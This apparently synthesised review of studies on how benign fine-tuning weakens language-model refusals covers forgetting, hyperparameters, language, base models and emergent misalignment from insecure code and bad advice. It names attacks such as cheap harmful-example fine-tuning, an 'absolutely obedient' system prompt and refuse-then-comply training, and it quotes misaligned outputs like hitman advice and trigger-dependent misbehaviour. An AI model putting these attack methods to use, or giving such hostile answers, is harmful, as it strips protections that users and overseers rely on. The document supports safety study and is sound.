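A neural network that learns one task and then another often gets worse at the first, because both tasks use the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning by treating safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second.

Researchers taught Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data. They used another model to label its answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. Averaged over three sets of requests, the share of answers labelled unsafe was 66.0% after training on maths problems, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

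The researchers then repeated the training with replay, a standard remedy for forgetting. They mixed in some of the old safety examples, equal to 5% of the customer's data, and penalized the model for departing from its earlier outputs on them. The harmful-compliance rate stayed below 1% on all three tasks, and the maths score was only slightly lower (22.0% instead of 24.8%).

Training on refusals works impressively as a remedy but is weak evidence about the cause, because it will make a model refuse more whatever had made it refuse less. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separates two parts of replay: training on written refusals and matching the original model's outputs. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B complied with 52.1% of harmful requests. A sequence of three harmless tasks raised that to 69.6% on average. Adding written refusals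 lowered it to 1.0%, far below the original rate, so the model had learned new caution as well as keeping the old. Matching the original outputs gave 46.7%, close to the original rate, which looks much more like preserving the model's existing caution.

Alssum and her colleagues also tried a method that gives better evidence for forgetting. It uses no safety examples and keeps the model's internal state close to the original's while the model trains on the customer's data. After maths training, the harmful-compliance rate was 2.7% with this method and 66.0% without it. The method can't have taught the model to refuse, so it must have preserved something that was already there.

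The effect of a dataset on safety depends partly on what the model has learned before it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama-3-8B on programming, German news summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. When the science questions came first, the harmful-compliance rate rose from 5.8% to 10.4%. When they came last, the rate averaged 47.7% at the end. A new task can also lower the rate. In one Mistral sequence, it fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after the final task, programming.

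Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, think the model keeps its internal signal for refusing during the early loss, and that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage, where this signal is turned into words. They therefore doubt that the model has forgotten how to refuse. In their experiments, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to break a model's refusals, and training on ten safety examples was then enough to bring the rate at which it complied with harmful requests back to 0%. Without retraining, forcing the damaged model to begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut that rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama 3.1 and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

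These results don't settle whether the models kept any of their safety training. Qi and his colleagues had already shown that even a model with no safety training appears safe when its response is made to begin with a refusal, so the success of starting with "I'm sorry" doesn't prove that any safety training survived. Quick relearning doesn't rule out forgetting either, since people also relearn a half-forgotten language faster than they first learned it.

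Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This result was close to guaranteed, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token. Their readings from earlier layers are more informative. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose sooner and higher.

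### Learning to stop refusing

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, which users would probably see as an improvement. Before training, Llama-3-8B refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound risky. After training on the three ordinary tasks in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, it refused an average of 12.3%. Its harmful-compliance rate also rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, so the model had become more willing to answer risky-sounding requests whether or not they were harmful.

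*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way harmless data could weaken refusals. Each training example moves a model from the answer it would have given toward the answer in the dataset. If the model would have refused, a helpful answer in the dataset trains it to comply instead. Harmful data has this effect, but harmless data can too. Models refuse some harmless questions because they sound dangerous, and training on helpful answers to those questions also moves the model from refusal to compliance.

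The researchers tested whether this lesson carries over to harmful requests. They altered ordinary questions so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to refuse them, then trained it to give the original harmless answers. Before training, the model refused questions from two of the datasets at similar rates, 94% and 91%. In one dataset, a surface cue marked the altered questions, so the model could learn to ignore the cue without changing its other refusals. After training on that dataset, it answered 5% of 520 harmful requests without a refusal phrase. After training on the other, which had no such cue, it answered 69% without one.

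Removing the cue wasn't enough; the model's initial refusals also had to be strong. When the altered questions had no cue but the model refused them only a third of the time, the proportion after training was 0.11. The researchers ran each condition only once, and an answer without a refusal phrase may be useless rather than harmful, so small differences between conditions mean little. But the gap between 0.05 and 0.69 is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

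Two experiments also showed a dose-response relationship. In the first, the answers stayed the same while the questions varied in how strongly they provoked refusals. Training on questions that provoked refusals more strongly made the model's answers more harmful, according to an automated judge. In the second, harmfulness rose as refusal-provoking questions made up a larger share of the training data. A content filter flagged none of the training examples as harmful.

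The same study shows the limits of this explanation. When the researchers trained on the original, unaltered questions with the same answers, the judge's harmfulness score did not rise. Learning to stop refusing therefore can't explain why maths problems weaken refusals in other studies, since a model has no reason to refuse a maths problem. Learning to stop refusing is more likely an extra danger with certain kinds of data.

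Some organizations may have that kind of data without knowing it. A clinic might train a model on questions about lethal doses, a criminal defence firm on how its clients' alleged frauds worked, and a security team on how a piece of malware avoids detection. These people have legitimate reasons to ask, but a cautious model may refuse many of their questions, which may even be why they fine-tune it. The organization would then supply expert answers to real questions, worded in many different ways, and could meet both conditions by accident.

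This is an inference, because Wang, Hu and colleagues altered general-purpose questions and did not use any organization's records. A clinic's questions also share a subject, which might serve as a cue, so that the model learns to answer medical questions but still refuses others. Before training begins, an organization can ask the original model the training questions and count how many it refuses. A high count would be a good reason to worry, but a low count would rule out only this one cause of safety loss.

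### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He et al. also tested whether some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. They ranked Alpaca examples by their similarity to a few harmful ones, comparing either gradients or the model's internal representations of the text. After training on the 100 examples with the most similar representations, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 71.0% of harmful requests, compared with 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

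When the researchers read the top-ranked examples, they found many lists and maths questions. They then chose 100 of each at random to test whether the format alone mattered.

| 100 Alpaca examples used for training | Harmful-compliance rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random examples | 13.0% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| Random maths questions | 56.3% |
| Most similar to harmful examples | 71.0% |

This result is awkward because many businesses want customized models to produce numbered steps and calculations. Choosing examples more carefully may help. When He and colleagues trained a model on 100 problems from a maths dataset, the harmful-compliance rate was 41.0% with randomly chosen problems and 19.4% with those ranked least similar to harmful data. But the safer problems may also have taught the model less. They raised its maths accuracy from 18.4% to 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for the random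 problems, although differences this small could be due to chance.

Guan and colleagues found damaging examples without using any harmful ones for comparison. They looked for outliers with unusually large gradients, which are roughly the examples whose answers the model was least likely to give. At first, over 90% of these outliers had very short answers. After the researchers corrected for length, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 outliers from Dolly, another public collection of instructions. The model's average harmfulness score was 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 after training on random examples.

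In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights throughout training, not just at the start and end. They first trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on extra safety data, and recorded the direction each copy's weights moved. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 harmless examples. Its weights moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safety direction.

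In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, most of the loss of safety came late in training. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the movement in the weights, then dropped below 1 as that movement slowed. Someone who tested a model like this halfway through training could easily conclude that the data was safe.

Some of the movement along the "harmful" direction may reflect learning to answer questions in general. The researchers found that direction by training a model to answer questions, which harmless fine-tuning also does, but they used a different training method to find the safe direction.

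The direction still helps predict which harmless examples will weaken refusals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored each example by how much more it would push the weights in the harmful direction than in the safe one. They divided the ranking into five groups of 1,000 examples and trained a separate model on each. Qwen3-8B models trained on Dolly examples complied with harmful requests at rates of 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%, from the highest-risk group to the lowest. The rates fell in the expected order in 10 of 12 such tests.

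The gradient version of the scores from He and colleagues ranked the groups correctly in one of six tests, and the scores from Guan and colleagues did so in none. These scores may still be good at finding the worst 100 examples, their intended purpose, but they give little information about the rest of a dataset.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, ranking the examples with an existing model that scores how safe a text is. The average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 44 percentage points, compared with 50 for their own method. Part of the danger may therefore be visible in the examples themselves, which would mean that some "harmless" datasets are not entirely harmless.

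### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. If a model's refusals depend on the opening words of its responses, then training on lists and very short answers should weaken refusals more than training on other examples, as it did. Training on answers to questions that the model used to refuse would change the same opening words. Forgetting describes the combined effect over a longer period of training, but doesn't identify which words or examples are responsible.

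However, the opening words can't be the only weak point. Wang, Hu and colleagues cite an attack that trains a model on answers that refuse first and then comply, which gets past defences that act only on the first tokens. Researchers also disagree about whether safety training disappears or only stops controlling the output. Guo and colleagues suggest that both may happen at different stages. After 100 examples, refusals collapsed while general knowledge suffered less. After 5,000, when training could change every weight, the models had also lost much of their general knowledge, which looks like ordinary forgetting.

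Studies disagree about whether a few bad examples cause the damage or almost any examples will do. This is the most important dispute for someone preparing a dataset, because if only a few were responsible, deleting them would solve the problem. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked safest, the harmful-compliance rate was only 3.8%. Guo and colleagues used a similar ranking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a rate of 52.7% after training on the safest examples, compared with 76.2% after training on random ones.

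The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs were the same in both studies, so the difference may come from the models, the test requests or the judges. The form of fine-tuning may matter too. Guo and colleagues adjusted every weight, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, and their safest 1,000 Alpaca examples left the same Llama 3.1 model with a rate of just 0.4%. Removing the riskiest examples will probably reduce the safety loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining data is safe.

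## How much safety is lost and which choices change it

After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model can be almost as safe as before or can answer as many as three-quarters of harmful requests. The training data explains part of this range. Much of the rest depends on choices that the customizer makes or a tool makes automatically, such as which model to start from, how many weights to train and how fast to train them.

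### The first measurements

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that researchers still use. It consists of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware and fraud. The researchers put every request to a model before and after fine-tuning. An automated judge (a model that labels another model's answers) then scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5, so it doesn't count answers that give a criminal only partial help.

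They trained every weight of Llama-2-7b-Chat, following Meta's official settings. They customized GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, which let customers choose only the number of epochs.

An honest customer who follows the instructions can still make a model much less safe. One epoch of training on the Alpaca dataset raised the harmfulness rate, the share of requests that got fully harmful answers, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. After training on Dolly, the rates were 23.9% and 12.1%. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its rate to 88.8%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than the rest.

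The researchers then raised the learning rate from Meta's setting of 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 128 to 64, 32 or 16. In the worst case, Llama 2's harmfulness rate after Alpaca training was about 46%, compared with 16% under Meta's settings. Smaller batches make the adjustments to the weights more erratic, and a higher learning rate makes them larger. Extra epochs did not reliably make the model more harmful. The researchers suspected that an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

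Both models are now obsolete, so the exact percentages matter less than the threefold difference between careful and careless settings on identical data.

### Why newer studies disagree

Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. In September, Guo and colleagues reported that training on 100 harmless examples raised Llama 3.1's harmful-compliance rate to between 60% and 86%, depending on the model version. In October, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 ordinary examples as a comparison for their altered questions, and its safety hardly changed.

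The table adds two other studies. In *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned models for four common business tasks and tested each with four kinds of harmful request. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues trained small models on harmless examples in nine languages. "Full" training adjusts every weight.

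| Study | Model | Training data | Method | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | Full | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | LoRA | Same | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | Same | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | Same | 7.3% | 9.1% |
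| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | Average harmfulness score, 1 to 5 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Jan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 code samples | LoRA | Harmful writing requests answered | 0% | 4% |
| Jan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 code samples | LoRA | Harmful coding requests answered | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | 1,000 English examples | LoRA | Harmful requests answered | 30.2% | 65.5% |
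| Hawkins and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,000 English examples | LoRA | Harmful requests answered | 83.2% | 69.8% |

Whether a study used full training or LoRA explains most of the apparent contradiction. Wang, Hu and colleagues, who found no loss, used LoRA. Guo and colleagues also found no loss when they used LoRA to train the standard version of Llama 3.1 on 100 examples. Two versions with extra safety training became less safe, but the loss was much smaller than under full training. Even the standard version became less safe when LoRA training used more examples. The rate reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples, and Jan and Hawkins and their colleagues found large losses with only 1,000.

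Differences in learning rate don't explain why the LoRA studies disagree with one another. LoRA software multiplies the added matrices by a scaling factor before adding them to the original weights, so a layer becomes W + (α/r)BA, where r is the number of columns in B and α is a setting. Hawkins and colleagues estimate the effective learning rate by multiplying the nominal rate by α/r. By this rough gauge, three of the studies trained at the same speed:

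- Guo and colleagues: 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0004
- Wang, Hu and colleagues: 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004
- Hawkins and colleagues: 8 × 0.00005 = 0.0004

Something else must explain why Gemma's rate doubled while Llama 3.1's barely changed. The models and the test requests both differ. Wang, Hu and colleagues also added matrices to only two of the tables in each layer, so their training adjusted fewer numbers.

The learning rate matters more for the 75.4% result. In their full training, Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 20, close to the settings that had tripled the loss in Llama 2. These settings also made the model less capable in general. After only 25 adjustments, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, whereas with LoRA it stayed at 68.2%. Someone who got this result at work might well discard the model for being less capable, without testing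 its safety. But the settings can't fully explain the 75.4% result, since He and colleagues used the same ones on Llama 2 and got only 13%.

The two autumn studies also used different measures, a percentage and an average score, but this explains little of the gap. With an average score of 1.13 and a minimum of 1, at most about 3% of the answers can have scored 5, which rules out anything close to 75% compliance. Judging errors and chance differences between training runs add some noise, but probably far too little to explain the gap.

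The choice of test requests matters much more. After training on code, Llama 3.1 still refused 96% of the harmful writing requests that Jan and colleagues gave it, such as a request for content that mocks an ethnic group. But it answered 90.2% of the harmful coding requests, up from 39.2%, and every request to translate harmful text, up from 29.4%. Someone who tested only the writing requests would have concluded that the training was safe. Each category had only about 50 requests, and translating a hateful sentence is arguably less serious than writing malware, but the rise on coding requests is hard to dismiss.

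The share of unsafe answers from a single fine-tuned model can vary widely with the prompts used to test it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and tested it on four sets of harmful prompts. The share of unsafe answers was 5.7%, 8.6% and 16.0% on three of the sets, and 57.5% on the fourth, which was designed to get around a model's safeguards.

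### Training more gently

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause most of the loss of safety, rather than fine-tuning itself. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches the program combines before adjusting the model. When they slowed the learning, they trained for more epochs to compensate. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

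With standard settings, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of harmful requests after training on Dolly, compared with 4.6% with the best settings. The better settings did not make the model less useful. Its score on a test of following instructions was 4.89 out of 10, up from 4.46. After training on Alpaca, the best settings cut unsafe answers from 18.5% to 8.1%, though the instruction score fell slightly. Two other models improved even more:

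| Model trained on Dolly | Unsafe answers, standard settings | Unsafe answers, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% | 18.3% |

LoRA gave a similar result to the best settings, with 3.7% unsafe answers for Llama 2. The researchers think both work because they keep the weights close to their original values. In their experiments, the further the weights had moved, the more harmful requests the model tended to answer.

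They also added random noise to the original model's weights, without training it. At a certain level of noise, the model stopped refusing, while its usefulness declined only slowly. The noise contained no examples, so a large enough change to the weights can evidently destroy refusals whatever its source. This supports the researchers' emphasis on settings, although random noise is a crude substitute for training, which moves the weights in particular directions.

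The claim that settings cause *most* of the loss is harder to assess because the comparison leaves out the original models. Without their starting rates, there is no way to tell how much of the remaining 13.3% or 18.3% is a loss and how much was already there. The best-tuned Llama 2 also answered fewer of a set of complicated but harmless prompts, 74.8% compared with 80.5% under standard settings, so some of its additional refusals were unnecessary.

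The researchers found the best settings by training many versions and measuring the safety of each, which they acknowledge is expensive. Non-specialists who don't test safety can't find the best combination. A lower learning rate and a larger batch are still reasonable defaults for them, and a tool could set these automatically.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that gains in capability inevitably reduce safety. It derives theoretical limits on this trade-off for two kinds of fine-tuning that try to protect safety, and relates the limits to factors such as the similarity of the datasets. Some trade-off may remain even with the best possible method, but many people still lose far more safety than they need to because they train too aggressively.

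### Why users may choose the worse setting

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, used LoRA to fine-tune three models on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, coding and translation, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate led to a much larger loss of safety in all three models and on most tasks, but it also generally produced better task accuracy. Customizers watch accuracy, so they might not choose the lower rate by default.

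A customizer who tries both learning rates and compares accuracy will therefore tend to choose the less safe model. The experiment is sensible, but the customizer didn't measure safety. Zhang and colleagues say their results challenge earlier research, which had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to create a harmful model by accident when training it for a specific task. They suggest that the earlier studies used cautious learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

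The higher learning rate is not unusual. Guo and Jan and their colleagues also used 0.0002 for LoRA training, so many customizers may be using a similar rate without having chosen it.

Kim and colleagues found that gentler settings could match or improve a model's usefulness, which seems to conflict with this result. The amount of training may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch, which may be too short for a model that learns ten times more slowly, while Kim and colleagues gave their slower models extra epochs. If this explanation is right, customizers could recover much of the lost accuracy by training longer at the lower rate, but they would need to know there was a reason to do so and pay for the extra computing time.

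### What the model learns to do

The training task also affects how much safety is lost, but its effect varies between models, so a customizer can't pick a safe task from a list. Zhang and colleagues measured the average share of unsafe answers across three sets of harmful requests after training at the higher learning rate. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 31.0% after training on school maths problems, 28.5% after coding and 14.0% after translation. For Qwen2.5-7B, school maths problems led to one of the lowest shares, 15.6%, and a set of harder maths problems led to the highest, 21.1%.

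Jan and colleagues found that coding was the most damaging of their four tasks overall. After training on code, GPT-4o-mini answered 48% of harmful coding requests, up from 12%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 16%, up from 8%. Training on summaries of scientific papers did less harm to GPT-4o-mini, which then answered 14% of the coding requests. Customers fine-tune these commercial models through the developer's service, so the problem isn't limited to models that people download.

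Some datasets seem to barely reduce safety. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples from Orca, a collection of explanations by GPT-4. The model gave no unsafe answers after training on 15,000 examples, and 0.2% of its answers were unsafe after 50,000, compared with 18.5% after about the same number of Alpaca examples. The Orca models also followed instructions about as well as the Alpaca model and better than the Dolly one.

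The researchers checked whether Orca resembled safety-training data. It did more than Alpaca or Dolly, but its similarity score was only 0.013, where identical data would score 1, and they doubted that this could explain the result. A possible explanation, which they did not test, is that GPT-4's detailed answers are close to what a safety-trained model would already write. Training on them would then change the weights less, and a larger share of that change would not affect refusals. If so, an organization might reduce the risk by rewriting terse training answers in a fuller style, but this would not suit one that wants terse answers.

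### Language

Many organizations fine-tune a model because it performs poorly in their language. To find out whether the language of the examples affects safety, Hawkins and colleagues generated 1,000 harmless English examples, checked them by hand for anything related to safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six small models on each version and tested them with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the training language. Native speakers checked the translated requests.

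The same training content had quite different effects in different languages. Before training, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests. Training in English raised this to 65.5%, in Portuguese to 72.0% and in Hindi to 76.8%. Lowering the LoRA scaling factor from 8 to 2 limited the rates to 44.1%, 36.8% and 44.8%, respectively. The scaling factor therefore mattered more than the language for this model, but even with the lower factor, training made it less safe in all three languages.

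Safety tests can miss the loss when they are in a different language from the training data. After training on Portuguese examples, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. But when tested in English, it generally became more cautious after training in other languages. A Brazilian company that trained it on local data and then ran a standard English safety test could easily conclude that the model was no less safe than before. Across the six models, testing in the training language showed a larger relative increase in compliance than the all-English experiment in two-thirds of cases.

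No language was consistently the most dangerous. Irish was the only one that didn't sharply raise compliance in Gemma-3-1B, but reviewers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples to be inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The model may have learned too little from the poor translations to change much.

### The starting model and its instructions

Customizers usually pick a model for its price, size or ability, but that choice can affect safety more than all the training settings. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of one set of harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues used, compared with 12.8% for Llama-3-8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. After training at the higher learning rate, Mistral's rate of unsafe answers averaged 78.8% across three sets of requests and seven tasks, while the other two models averaged about 20%. Mistral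 also lost a substantial amount of safety at the lower learning rate, so careful settings would not have made it a safe choice.

Very small models are a particular concern because they are the cheapest to train and the easiest to run on a phone or laptop. Hawkins and colleagues found larger changes in models with around one billion weights than in those with three or four billion. Qwen3-0.6B, which Hugging Face used as the example in its fine-tuning tutorial, complied with 83.2% of their harmful English requests before anyone had fine-tuned it. That rate fell to 69.8% after English training and 36.5% after Hindi training. The model also answered fewer harmless requests, and the researchers suspect that it had become worse at answering anything rather than safer.

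A high safety score before training is no guarantee either. Guo and colleagues gave two copies of Llama 3.1 extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Both then refused every harmful request in the test, whereas the standard version complied with 6.2%. The researchers trained all three on the same kind of harmless data:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Before | After 100 examples, full training | After 100 examples, LoRA | After 5,000 examples, LoRA |
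|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The copy trained on 256 safety examples had a perfect score before fine-tuning but did worse than the standard version in every test afterward. The larger amount of safety training helped in two of the three comparisons. A small amount of extra refusal training may produce a high score without making the behaviour durable, so a customizer can't rely on the developer's published safety results to predict how a model will respond to further training.

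Customizers also write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every conversation. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt for training and testing in each experiment, so that any change in safety came from the training. Organizations may revise their system prompt months after training a model, and these experiments don't measure how that affects safety.

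The system prompt and the training examples can also weaken safety in combination. Qi and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told the model to be absolutely obedient, but the original GPT-3.5 Turbo still refused every harmful request. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten examples in which the model cheerfully agreed to harmless requests under that prompt, and its harmfulness rate rose to 87.3%. This was a deliberate attack, with wording that few businesses would choose, but a company could innocently do something similar, though milder, by giving its assistant a new name, telling it always to do what the customer asks and training it on conversations in which it does.

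### From experiments to models in use

All these figures come from models that researchers trained themselves, mostly on public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They show that large accidental losses are possible with ordinary data and common settings, but not how often they occur. Measuring that would require an audit like those done on spreadsheets, where auditors inspected files that people had built for their own work. An audit of AI models would take a sample of the fine-tuned models that organizations and hobbyists use, and give each one and its original the same harmful requests.

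The share of customized models that become less safe could be lower than the experiments suggest, because many customizers use LoRA on small datasets, which did little harm in several studies, and some start from models that stay relatively safe after fine-tuning. It could also be higher, because researchers who study safety know to look for a problem. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues describe fine-tuning as routine for ordinary users and say that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that their models have become less safe. This is a judgment rather than a survey result, but it is plausible because the common tools give users little information about safety.

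## How flawed training examples can change a model's wider behaviour

The training examples discussed so far have been correct, and the harm has been models refusing fewer harmful requests. Real datasets also contain mistakes. A model fine-tuned on wrong answers will predictably learn to give more of them. In some experiments, such models also began giving hostile or dangerous answers to questions on quite different subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

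### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the researchers first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer alter the copy. Neither the request nor the answer mentions security.

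The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and an automated judge scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. One fine-tuned model advised a user who'd had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

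The 20% figure is probably too high as a general rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on three other datasets for comparison. Secure code did not cause the effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests removed its refusals but did not make it hostile in the same broad way. The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, so a model can pass a refusal test and still have this problem.

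The remaining dataset contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. Training on it had little effect, so the researchers suggested that the apparent intent matters more than the code itself. An assistant looks malicious if it slips a security flaw into someone's program, but not if the user asked for the flaw. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that models trained on this dataset could still give misaligned answers. When they put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 models did so 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

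### Wrong advice and the "toxic persona"

Few businesses would train a model on thousands of security flaws, but many have some bad advice in their files. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

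Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields tested made it misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code. Training on correct answers had no such effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and are also harder for a reviewer to spot. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the automated grader rewarded wrong answers, so a bad scoring rule could cause the same problem as bad examples.

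To find out why, the OpenAI researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into patterns called features, of which there were about 2.1 million. One feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

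Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. Fine-tuning makes the target answers more likely. If those answers are all bad advice, making the model more like a character who gives bad advice makes them all more likely. Such a character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

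### How many bad examples it takes

The OpenAI team also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. Other researchers have found effects at much lower shares, but they measured different things. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), for example, measured honesty.

| Study | Model | Flawed examples | Share of data | Effect |
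|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 75% | Mild misalignment on ordinary questions |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Misalignment on ordinary questions |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 5% | Misalignment when the prompt asked for code-style answers |
| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Qwen2.5-7B | Misaligned answers | 1% | Honesty score fell by 25% |
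| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned answers | 1% | Honesty score fell by 8% |

Dubiński and colleagues' results are the most troubling, because mixing in good data seemed to hide the problem. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers told it to format them like code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

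If a company's flawed examples all concern one product, the customized model could misbehave mainly when customers mention that product. No experiment has established a share of flawed data that is safe for every model and subject. Customizers also cannot rely on a standard list of examples to delete, because *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most influential bad examples differ between model families and sizes.

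Early results suggested that the change was easy to reverse. The OpenAI researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. When they instead used a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were misaligned.

Later results are less encouraging. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) appeared to repair a Qwen2.5-14B model with 40 examples of sound financial advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations, and it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the code format, about ten times its rate on plain questions. That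 rate is low, but someone testing only plain questions would have thought the repair nearly complete.

### Smaller and newer models

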